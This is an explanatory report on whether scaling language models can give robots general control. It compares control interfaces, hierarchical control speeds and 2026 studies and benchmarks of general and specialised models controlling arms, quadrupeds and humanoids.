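# Can scaling language models give robots general control, or is robotics an engineering problem?

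## What do robots need, and what are the two sides arguing about?

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many jobs in homes, offices and factories, including places it has never been in before. No such machine exists yet. Industrial robots mostly repeat one motion, such as welding a car body, in surroundings that engineers designed for it. They lack general control intelligence, the ability to control a body competently across tasks, objects and places they weren't specifically trained for.

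Large language models (LLMs) have become a leading candidate to supply that ability. An LLM is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Current LLMs can also process images. Some roboticists expect progress in these models to carry over to robots, either directly or through the same training method. Others think a useful robot, especially a consumer robot, will come from better hardware, well-tested software and long work on reliability. Each view looks more plausible for some parts of a robot's job than for others.

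### Clearing a table

Suppose a person tells a robot in a kitchen to clear the table. The cameras deliver grids of coloured pixels. The software has to work out from these that there are four plates (two of them stacked), a half-full glass, and a phone that should not go in the dishwasher, and where each of them is. One current method uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. In *HANDOFF* (2026), a paper on controlling a humanoid robot, the VLM marks points and boxes on the camera picture, and the software matches those marks to depth-camera readings to get positions in space.

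Next, the robot needs a plan, such as removing the glass first, leaving the phone, and scraping the plates before stacking them. LLMs have been good at this kind of planning for years. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Google's SayCan system of April 2022, in which an LLM broke the cleaning of a spill into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. The LLM's general knowledge kept it from choosing a placemat as the rag. But it could not control the robot's arm, so separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, and that turned out to be the bigger obstacle.

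The movement itself is hard for reasons that people rarely notice. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and stepping forward changes its reach, as the humanoid maker Figure notes in *Introducing Helix 02*. Plates are slippery and come out of messy piles. A dishwasher rack leaves only centimetres to spare, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*. The margin is smaller for a glass of water, where an error of under a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries the glass or drops it, according to the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, 2025).

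A large part of a robot's job is recovering when something goes wrong, such as when a plate sticks to the one beneath it or a fork slides off. In one of Figure's demonstrations, a humanoid running the company's Helix 02 software emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions and no human help. A robot that performed each of 61 actions correctly 99% of the time, but could not recover from a mistake, would finish the whole job only about 54% of the time. To finish nine times in ten, it would need to get each action right about 99.8% of the time. A robot that replays a fixed motion cannot recover at all. Figure's video shows recovery from small errors, but it is one filmed run with no success rate given.

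### Policies, and how people train them

In robotics, a policy is any program or network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. An engineer can write one by hand. The common alternative since 2023 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM) already trained on web data, called the backbone, and train it further to produce movements, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

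Google's RT-2 (July 2023) was the first VLA. Lee (2026) describes how it works in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The model receives an instruction and one camera image, then outputs a short row of numbers that give the gripper's next position, its angle, and how far it should open. The arm moves a few inches, the model receives a new image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for a task as small as moving a can across a counter.

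RT-2 learned those numbers from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Google's workers did this more than 130,000 times in 17 months, with 13 robots. Training a policy to reproduce the recorded movements is called imitation learning. For each recorded moment, the policy predicts the next movement, and training adjusts it to shrink the gap between its prediction and what the person did. The main drawback, Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*, is that every example requires a robot and a person, and no collection of robot recordings compares in size with the text on the internet.

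In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy improves by trial and error, using a score as feedback. Trial and error with real dishes gets expensive because they break, so much of it happens in simulation. Figure used RL to train the part of Helix 02 that keeps the robot upright. It ran the training in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, then moved the result to physical robots.

The control interface is the level at which a model commands a robot. SayCan's LLM chose steps for other software to carry out, while RT-2 produced gripper positions. Kadam and Parsa report that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two general models that Google introduced in October and November 2026, control arms by writing and running code. At the lowest level, a model would set the torque of each motor. "An LLM controlled a robot" can refer to any of these levels, which differ enormously in difficulty.

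### From minutes to milliseconds

The parts of the table-clearing job also run at very different speeds. Engineers measure these speeds in hertz (Hz), or times per second. Most humanoids have a stack of layers, each faster than the one above. The table compares HANDOFF and Helix 02 with the system in *WB-WAM* (2026), another paper on humanoid control.

| System | Goals and scene | Body movement | Motor commands |
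|---|---|---|---|
| *HANDOFF* | Task reasoner 0.001 Hz, VLM 0.1 Hz | 50 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Helix 02 (Figure) | Slow reasoning about goals, no rate given | 200 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| *WB-WAM* | New movement plan about once a second | 20 Hz, with balance and tracking at 50 Hz | 500 Hz |

HANDOFF's task reasoner runs at 0.001 Hz, or about once every 17 minutes. That is often enough for an instruction like "clear the table" but too slow to respond to a slipping glass. A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In that time, the lowest layer of Helix 02 issues nearly 400 commands. By Williams's account, the largest version of RT-2 managed one to three commands a second, so it would issue one at most.

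Developers reduce this mismatch by having the model compute a series of future movements at once, called a chunk, which the robot plays back at a higher rate. A VLA called π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can still move arms at up to 50 Hz, according to figures that Kadam and Parsa collected. The drawback is that the robot can't use new camera images to adjust its hand movements during a chunk. In WB-WAM, the robot carries out 20 movements at 20 Hz before the model receives another image, so nothing the camera picks up can change where the hands are going for one second. The layer beneath keeps correcting the body's balance, but it has no information about objects such as a glass.

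A better LLM plainly helps with the slow layers. Whether it helps further down is a large part of the dispute.

### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between easy plans and hard movements is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It is the observation that reasoning has been easier to automate than perception and movement, although people find reasoning harder. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, supports this by noting that ChatGPT came before any capable home robot.

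He also stresses that the paradox is based on observation, not theory. It describes what engineers managed to automate first. It is a reasonable warning against assuming that a model that passes law exams can also load a dishwasher, but it doesn't tell us when robots will manage such tasks or set a limit on what they can do. Goldberg notes that training in simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. So some kinds of movement have become much easier to automate while others have stayed hard, and the paradox doesn't predict which.

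Applying it in 2023, Lambert expected language models to give robots basic reasoning about objects and directions, but not to tell them how to drive a set of motors. In September 2026 OpenAI released a general model, GPT-6 Astra, that according to Williams specifies the exact positions a gripper should move through. Earlier general LLMs had mostly given instructions for a robot model to carry out, so Astra works at least one layer closer to the motors. Gripper positions are still some way above motor voltages, though, and Astra pauses for seconds between movements.

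### Four positions

The argument took its present form in 2023. The Conference on Robot Learning ran from 6 to 9 November that year, according to Kim (2023) in *Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) 2023 Note*. More than 900 people attended, and the dominant question was whether training a large neural network on a very large dataset could solve robotics. An attendee set out the arguments in IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024). The most common argument for "yes" was by analogy with vision and language, where scale had recently solved problems that had looked intractable three or four years before. A workshop debate at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, took up nearly the same question in 2023 under the title *Scaling models and data size is sufficient for deploying robots*.

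Public debates on this question make the field look more evenly split than it is. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes six prominent roboticists debating whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a large robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. But according to the commentary *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, the organisers assigned the speakers their sides, and all six personally respected hybrids of learning and hand-built models. In the wider field there are at least four positions, and many people hold parts of several.

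**Stronger general models will learn to control robots.** On this view, the companies that build chatbots will end up building robot brains largely as a by-product. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could well do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes, and is too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model for when the connection fails. These are serious objections to using Astra in a kitchen today, but they are weaker against the broader position because they mostly concern speed and size, which can both improve without any new understanding of movement.

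**The language-model recipe works, but only with robot data at scale.** On this view, the training method carries over to robots. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots will follow the path of LLMs, with imitation learning on a huge scale and then RL. He places the field at an early stage of that path because it has no equivalent of the web to draw on. Sergey Levine of Berkeley told Communications of the ACM that LLMs lack grounding in the physical world, and that one remedy is to train them further on robot data. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who argued for data in the 2025 debate, said there that applying language models directly to robots is insufficient, and that robots need training on force, motion and touch.

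The line between these two positions is blurry. Vedder writes that Astra's training included teleoperation recordings and videos filmed from a person's viewpoint. If he is right, the best evidence for general models is also evidence for robot data, and nobody can tell from Astra's performance alone how much each contributed.

**We already know enough, and the remaining work is engineering.** In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes this work in warehouses and factories. For each new application, people have to assemble systems for perception, grasping, motion planning and recovery, and the result has to be fast and reliable outside a carefully chosen demonstration. Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now with a mixture of learning and older methods. Lambert thought in 2023 that research was going well but that nobody had yet found the right form of home robot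 to sell. He only partly fits this position, because he also thought robots were far from adapting to new environments.

**An ability is missing, and finding it takes research.** Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who has founded several robot companies, told Communications of the ACM that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." He considers dexterity the hard problem. Others look to world models, networks that predict how a scene will change. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that these appeal to computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models. A sense of touch and a new kind of learning are different remedies, so this camp agrees that something is missing more than it agrees on how to supply it. Its claim is hard to test, because almost any failure by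 a robot can be taken as evidence of a missing ability. It becomes testable when someone names a task that no amount of data or computing power will let a robot do without that ability.

### Two meanings of "engineering problem"

People who call robotics an engineering problem may mean that it needs no scientific breakthrough, only money, testing and time. Or they may mean that robots should be designed with separate modules, which people build from known geometry and physics and use for work that others would leave to a trained network. These two claims are easy to confuse, but in practice one can be true without the other.

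Figure, for example, plans to keep scaling what it has, with no appeal to new science, which fits the first meaning. It firmly rejects the second. In Helix 02, it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a learned network of 10 million parameters, and it describes the traditional arrangement of separate controllers (walk, stop, steady, reach, grasp, walk again) as slow and brittle. Even so, people at Figure decided to use three learned layers and chose what each should do.

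Goldberg's view is nearly the reverse. He wants hand-designed modules in working robots now, because engineers can test, repair and replace each one separately. But he considers physically accurate simulation of handling objects an unsolved "Grand Challenge", and he accepts that learning will eventually surpass the modules. He sees the modules as a way to get robots into paid work, where they can collect the data that general-purpose robots will need. Vedder is wary of both meanings because he expects large-scale learning to win and thinks one real research problem is left, getting RL to work for robots.

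The same news can therefore count differently for each meaning of "engineering problem". Suppose a home robot sold well, ran almost entirely on learned networks, and was built with methods already known in 2026. That would support the claim that no breakthrough was needed, but count against the case for hand-designed modules. A warehouse full of robots with carefully engineered modules shows that modular design is commercially worthwhile in warehouses, but leaves open whether anyone knows how to build a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

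## How much does a language model's control of a robot depend on the interface?

A language model can appear almost unable to control a robot or fairly good at it, depending on what it has to send to the machine. Three studies from the first seven months of 2026 show how large the difference is. They predate GPT-6 Astra and the other general models of that autumn, so their scores are better evidence about interfaces than about what the newest models can do.

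Before those models appeared, the common view was that LLMs could help a robot plan but not fully control it. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) gives the usual reasons: LLMs respond too slowly, have a poor sense of space, and understand too little about physical cause and effect. Changing the interface helps separate these problems, because each interface handles a different part of the work for the model.

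### Ways to connect a model to a robot

The most demanding way for a language model to make a robot arm pick up a glass is to set each motor's torque, or twisting force. It's easier for the model to specify the angle each joint should reach, because a small control program in the robot then works out the torques. It's easier still to specify where the gripper should go, because a geometric calculation called inverse kinematics then finds the joint angles.

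None of that software has learned anything about glasses. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, therefore allows inverse kinematics, but it counts a language model as the policy only if no other learned policy sits between the model and the robot.

The model can instead write a controller, a program that reads the sensors and moves the arm. The program runs at the speed of ordinary software, and the model only has to look at the outcome and revise the code. The model can also set up reinforcement learning. It writes the reward function, chooses a network, trains it in simulation, and uses the resulting policy to control the robot.

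The remaining option is for the language model to supervise a policy that somebody else has trained. A walking policy might take a speed and a direction as input and control the legs itself. A VLA might generate arm movements for the language model to accept, edit or replace.

These arrangements differ in when the model has to reason. A model that sets torques must reason while the robot is moving, and nothing else will catch its mistakes. With a program or a newly trained policy, most of the reasoning happens before the robot moves. A supervising model also reasons during the movement, but the policy it supervises can keep the robot upright in the meantime.

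### Twelve models and six bodies

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published in July, tested all of these arrangements with six versions of the company's Claude model and six models from other companies. The simplest bodies were an upside-down pendulum, a hopping robot, and a pair of pinball flippers that had to keep a ball in the air. The researchers invented the flipper task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. The harder bodies were a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 driven joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm fixed in place. Almost all of the tests ran in simulation, with some additional trials on a physical Go2.

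For the simple bodies and the legged robots, the simulator paused while a model chose its next action, so those results show what the models could do if they were fast enough. The arm's simulator kept running while the model chose.

The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, the weakest model, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest. The score averages normalized results from very different tasks and excludes navigation with a trained walking policy, so it is not a completion rate. The increase shows fast progress, although the most consistent gains came with the high-level interfaces.

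On the simple robot bodies, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones on their first attempt. But they improved more from one attempt to the next, because they learned more from their mistakes.

No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by driving its joints, writing a controller or training a policy. Later Claude models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

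The quadruped was easier to control. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote Python controllers that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote controllers that were about as good, but did far worse when they had to control the motors directly. But only a few models balanced the robot robustly on the first attempt, and Opus 4.6 never got it to stand when the starting positions included lying on its back.

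The models' failure to train a standing policy for the humanoid is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because an experienced engineer might also have struggled with so few simulations. Each model had four hours and, by default, at most 32 parallel copies of the simulation, whereas Figure used more than 200,000 for Helix 02.

### Knowing where the plate is

The arm tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received a camera view and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it returned seven numbers describing the next movement. It never received the objects' coordinates.

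Each model made 200 attempts (40 tasks with five starting arrangements each), and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, completing 11 attempts. Newer models usually got further before failing and were more likely to reach and touch the right object.

Berman and colleagues raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts) by adding a cursor to the gripper's camera picture. The model could move this red X around and look up which object was under it and how far away that object was. The arm and its commands stayed the same, so clumsy movement alone probably doesn't explain these low scores.

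Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference, although they carried similar information. The models apparently needed a direct answer about one point because they couldn't reliably extract it from a picture. A compass reading also helped every model that steered the quadruped. So a good part of what looked like poor motor control was poor measurement, which is easier to fix with engineering, since a depth camera and an object detector could supply the same answer on a physical robot.

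### The speed calculation

The pauses hid a large gap in speed. Berman and colleagues estimate that driving the legged robots' joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Models that answered without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which made them roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. Faster computing alone would have to double their speed eight or nine times to close the gap.

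Reasoning widens the gap between how quickly a model responds and how quickly the robot needs commands. With high reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, which is about 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

A walking robot controlled this way would fall before the second command arrived. A standing body behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its weight sits 70 centimetres above the ankles and nothing corrects it, a lean of one degree grows to 45 degrees in a little over a second.

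Slow responses from the model mainly make a fixed arm take longer to finish a job, because its motors hold it still between commands and a plate on a counter stays where it is. In the study, a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, so a job of 50 movements would last about 4 to 12 minutes. That would be irritating in a kitchen but might be acceptable in a laboratory that runs overnight. Since the arm can hold still between commands, the delay probably doesn't explain its low scores.

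The arm loses this advantage as soon as something moves, such as a glass sliding off the table. Later models have the same problem. In *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 timing-sensitive tasks when the simulator waited for it and 17 when the simulator kept running.

Written controllers and trained policies avoid most of the difficulty because an ordinary computer can run a small program 83 times a second, while the language model takes several seconds to choose a direction.

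### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues gave the quadruped a ready-made walking policy. The language model received pictures from a forward camera and sent back speeds and turns. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and noticing that something was corrupting the robot's commands. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 with its best reasoning setting, compared with about 40 for Opus 4.6.

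When walking was handled for them, the models failed mostly because they lost track of where the robot was or couldn't plan a long route in advance. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each had twenty practice runs on a long course that they had to plan from a map, and neither completed it.

In trials on the physical Go2, the models made stranger versions of the same mistakes. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it. Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can directly ahead was safely off to the left, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors using vision alone. A person could easily steer the same robot around that lap with a joystick, so its legs can't explain these failures.

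For the arm, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept the proposal, change it or substitute its own. On the 40 LIBERO tasks, every language model did much better with this help than without it, but worse than MolmoAct running alone.

Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, was a worse supervisor here than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It overrode MolmoAct too often, including when not intervening would have succeeded.

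The researchers then created three tasks in similar scenes that MolmoAct could not complete. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 succeeded in some attempts, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share. With 36 attempts per model, the exact ranking is uncertain, but even a few successes are meaningful because MolmoAct alone had none.

### Programs with and without building blocks

Writing code is the middle option, and its results depend heavily on which functions the code can call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. Ken Goldberg, who advocates hand-designed modules, was one of the project's two senior advisers.

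In the easier versions, the model could use high-level functions that people had written. To lift a red cube, its program could get the cube's position, get a suitable grasp, and send the gripper there. In the harder versions, the model had to build those functions from smaller parts by outlining the cube in the camera image, turning depth readings into points in space, planning a grasp, converting the grasp from the camera's coordinates to the room's, and solving for the joint angles. Models had one chance to write the program in each trial, and each version of a task had 100 trials.

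Average success fell as fewer ready-made blocks were available. Program crashes accounted for only part of the drop, so many programs must have run without errors and still failed at the task.

People did much better with the same functions. Seven of the paper's authors wrote reference programs that averaged 88.5% success, and no model matched them in a single attempt with the small parts. The comparison was unequal, because the human programmers could test and revise their work while the models submitted first drafts. The programmers spent up to a day on the cube tasks and two to three weeks each on inserting a peg and passing an object between arms.

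The gap narrowed when models could also revise their programs. Fu and colleagues let them run code, read the output, and receive a written description of what had changed in the scene. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with the small parts as with the high-level blocks. The team then built a fuller system, CaP-Agent0, which combines nine draft programs at each turn and reuses helper functions from earlier successes. It equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. This time the comparison gave the model an advantage, because the human programs ran once and couldn't check the scene again and retry. Still, the result shows that extra computing can replace some of the structure that people would otherwise have to design.

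Written descriptions helped more than raw camera pictures, which lowered success compared with text output alone. Berman and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in older Claude models, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better with pictures than with descriptions. Because the two set-ups differ, this is only weak evidence that models were already getting better at using camera pictures.

Good building blocks also let a small model control a robot fairly well. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a coding model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, to write such programs. On a physical arm, training raised its success rate at stacking cubes from 12% to 76%, measured over 25 attempts, compared with 84% for human-written code. The model largely avoided the sim-to-real gap because it had learned only which functions to call and in what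 order, and those functions handled perception and movement in both settings.

### Success without demonstrations

Tsui, Fang and Hwu (January 2026) report much higher scores in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*. They used a standard software kit for coding agents to have Opus 4.5 control simulated arms by writing Python scripts. The agent wrote a script, ran it, read what had happened and tried again. Without recorded demonstrations or robot training, it succeeded on 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks, 85.7% of 70 trials in a second test suite, and 48 of 50 tasks in a third.

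For example, in one task the agent had to put a black bowl on a cabinet, and its first script failed to lift the bowl. The agent compared coordinates and found that the bowl had moved nearly five centimetres by the time the gripper arrived, because the gripper was pushing it away. The agent rewrote the approach so that the gripper came straight down, and it succeeded on the fifth attempt.

The simulator gave the agent the exact position of every object, which a camera-equipped robot in a kitchen would rarely have, and told it whether each attempt had worked. Standard controllers carried out the movements. An attempt at a task counted as a success if the agent eventually found a script that worked, which took about 26 tries and 25 minutes on average for the hardest group of tasks. With real plates, the failed tries could cause breakage. Tsui and colleagues consider the method better suited,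 for now, to producing training examples in simulation than to running a robot in real time.

Tasks based on LIBERO appear in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| What the language model produces | What it has to work with | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper movements (Berman and colleagues) | Camera images and force readings | 40 from LIBERO | 0 to 5.5%, depending on the model |
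| Gripper movements (Berman and colleagues) | The same, plus the cursor | 10 from LIBERO | 32% for Mythos Preview (6% without the cursor) |
| Programs built from small parts (Fu and colleagues) | Images, object outlines, grasp planning and feedback | 30 from LIBERO-PRO, with moved objects or changed instructions | 12 to 26%, depending on the group of tasks |
| Scripts of gripper positions (Tsui and colleagues) | Exact object positions and repeated attempts | 120 from LIBERO | 84.9% |

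The tasks and scoring differ between rows, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to dismiss. Both tests used the same type of simulated arm. Berman and colleagues also tested Opus 4.5, and none of the models they tested scored above 5.5% in direct control.

Several things changed at once between those rows, and the January study doesn't fully establish which mattered most. Retries clearly helped, since a limit of ten attempts per task had held success on LIBERO to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues tested scene resets and access to the objects' exact state separately with GPT-6 Astra, and found that resets helped more.

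### What does the language model contribute?

These results may mean that a high-level interface reveals the language model's planning and judgment, while the trained policy beneath it supplies the motor skill. The MolmoAct experiment is a good test of this because it includes each part alone and both together.

On the familiar tasks, the policy, MolmoAct, clearly supplied the skill. It did best alone, the language models did very badly alone, and the combinations fell in between. The combined scores aren't evidence of good planning, because a supervisor that approved every proposal without looking would have matched MolmoAct and beaten all the language models. Judging a language model by its success through a high-level interface requires comparing that success with what the policy achieves by itself.

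The change in the models' behaviour between tasks is better evidence of judgment. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 usually followed MolmoAct on familiar tasks, where it was competent, but much less often on new tasks, where it wasn't. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed it about equally often on both. The newer models could apparently tell when MolmoAct was failing, though they often couldn't fix the problem.

*CaP-X* also supports the planning half of the claim. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0, which writes programs, with π0.5, a trained VLA policy from Physical Intelligence, on the altered LIBERO tasks. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 averaged 25% and CaP-Agent0 about 20%. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 fell below 1% and CaP-Agent0 scored about 16%. Neither system is close to usable, but CaP-Agent0 kept some of its ability when the request changed, while π0.5 lost nearly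 all of it.

Tsui and colleagues moved the arm with standard position controllers rather than a trained movement policy. These controllers were good enough to lift bowls and stack cubes once the software had the objects' positions. Engineers may therefore already know how to supply the missing motor skill for slow handling of rigid objects.

For tasks that involve contact or balance, though, the language models of early 2026 did need a more skilled controller beneath them. The same agent failed all five attempts at inserting a peg, even with perfect knowledge of its position. Fu and colleagues likewise describe program-based control as brittle for insertion and pouring, which need continuous adjustment. No language model in the Anthropic study could get the humanoid to its feet.

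It is less clear what the language model contributed on the three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do. A language model could make an attempt succeed by giving a better instruction, or by replacing MolmoAct's movement with its own, which would be motor control, however limited. Berman and colleagues counted any change as a departure from MolmoAct's advice, so their figures don't distinguish between the two.

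A September 2026 evaluation by the robotics company Galbot measured how much of a robot's movement came from GPT-6 Astra and how much came from the trained policy π0.5. On ten two-armed tasks, π0.5 produced 85.6% of the combined system's control steps, even with a much stronger language model in charge. The combined system succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 26% for Astra without the policy (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026)).

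## Did the language models of autumn 2026 overtake models built for robots?

In 2025, language models were far worse than people even at controlling a robot that only had to drive around. Butter-Bench, published that year by the company Andon Labs, had them control a robot vacuum cleaner on errands related to delivering butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people completed 95%. The robot had no arms, so difficulty handling objects can't explain the gap.

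By one ranking, general language models had overtaken models built for robots by late November 2026, when they held the first two places. But in the autumn's most detailed comparison, run in October, the specialised models still handled objects much better, and the general models remain slow and expensive to run. Several of the other tests included no robot-specific models, so they are good evidence of how fast language models were improving but can't show which kind of model was ahead.

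### The last few millimetres

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day RoboCurve, a Y Combinator start-up that builds robot tests and publishes its test software, released the first results from a physical robot. Astra chose the gripper positions and inverse kinematics converted them into joint angles, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The robot put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in 2 of 20.

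Twenty attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate on the puzzle could be anywhere from about 1% to about 32%. Even so, the puzzle is clearly much harder than the bowl task, because the bowl leaves room for an error of several centimetres and the recess leaves almost none. By the time precise alignment matters, the piece is already touching the board, and a small push in the wrong direction jams it.

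A larger test showed the same split. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua, Berkeley and elsewhere ran Astra on the 42 tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo. 徐 (2026) reports in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* that they described its abilities as highly polarised. Astra did well on unfamiliar tasks that needed understanding but little precision, and markedly worse on tasks that needed precision, quick reactions or complicated work with two arms.

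Astra briefly topped RoboDojo, which also ranks robot-specific models, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2, according to Williams. Its lead was wider in an Nvidia study, where an agent running Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated manipulation benchmark and specialised models on the same leaderboard reached 51.0%, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*. O'Shei doubts that such scores will carry over to real workplaces.

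Scores like these depend heavily on the benchmark. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that putting Astra into his lab's robot framework raised scores on all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. If a general model can score 99% on one set of tests, 75% on another and 10% on a wooden puzzle, the first set probably no longer tests anything roboticists find hard.

### A near-tie that hides two large gaps

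The most detailed comparison comes from RoboColiseum, a simulation platform that opened in August 2026. Its 78 tasks fall into four groups: following instructions, understanding space, coping with disturbances, and general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. RoboColiseum published results for four general models on 20 October, and 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) describes the results in detail.

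Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 out of 100 overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 70.91 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 66.86. Two specialised policies, Paimon with 77.54 and HiDream-O1-Embodied with 76.92, were still narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

These totals are close because two large differences roughly cancel out. Opus, Astra and Sol each beat the best specialised policy at following instructions and at understanding space. But in general manipulation, the four general models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, while the specialised policies listed in the report scored between 63.20 and 66.13.

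The general models and the specialised policies weren't tested under identical conditions. The general models worked through a shared control framework, Agent2Act. The model chose the next target based on the scene, and the framework checked the choice, converted it into robot motion and returned the result. The specialised policies kept their own training and settings. Argon ran at medium reasoning effort because high effort was too slow for a large test, so its last place partly reflects that setting. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in manipulation.

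Some of the failures help explain this. In a trial outside the ranking, Astra recognised a cooking pot but didn't work out how to grasp it, and reached for it at an awkward angle. When the researchers spelled out how to hold it, the robot lined up with the handles and lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

Adding a description to the prompt did not fix other failures. Astra picked up a phone but could not line the connector up with the charging port. When it controlled hands with 20 finger joints each, it moved the fingers and adjusted the wrists but never got a stable hold on a bowl, even after the researchers supplied the position and shape of the fingers and palms. A better prompt can solve the pot problem, but holding the bowl requires several fingers to press in the right places at once, and nobody has yet found a prompt that achieves this.

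RoboColiseum's team also removed parts of the framework to find out which ones Astra relied on. With the full framework, Astra completed nine of ten tasks. Without explicit feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, it completed eight. The extra effort is more telling than the one-task difference. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average run went from 32.50 to 58.26 minutes, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Astra also completed all four block-fitting layouts with a record of its earlier actions, but only two without it. In the two failures, it had already picked up the block and then kept repeating much the same attempt to place it.

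Poor images lowered every general model's score for following instructions. The testers dropped frames at random, partly covered the lens and added noise. Opus lost about 20 points, Argon 26, Astra 32 and Sol 77, which took Sol from 95.50 to about 18. A robot that cooks or washes up will often have steam or grease on its cameras, so these losses may matter more for household use than the ranking.

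All of these results came from simulation. 新智元 reports that the platform's promoters put the correlation between its scores and results on physical robots at 89.5%. That is encouraging, but a correlation measured on one group of policies may not hold for a language model working through a new framework. The team's own trials on a physical two-armed robot did at least follow the same pattern as the simulations. Astra selected, placed and stacked objects slowly but successfully. In a longer clothes-folding task, it grasped the corners of the garment but failed to finish the job.

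### Two arms on a real table

Toloka, a company that sells training data to AI developers, ran the clearest test of what the model should do on a physical robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes three ways of using Astra on the same two-armed robot, with the same underlying controller for gripper positions and speeds.

In the first set-up, Astra wrote a conventional robotics program that detected objects with a separate vision model, built a three-dimensional scene, and planned a path for the arm. One engineer got the program working in a couple of evenings, a job that Toropov says used to take several engineers several months. The program succeeded in 60% of 20 scenes with one object and one container. It succeeded in 30% of 20 harder scenes, where the robot had to pick a named object out of three and choose between two containers.

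In another set-up, Astra chose from a menu of ready-made movements with text descriptions. It managed 25% on the easier scenes.

In the third arrangement, Astra used the camera images to direct the movement itself. This worked in 18 of the 20 harder scenes, at about $5 per attempt. The conventional program succeeded in 6 of 20, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

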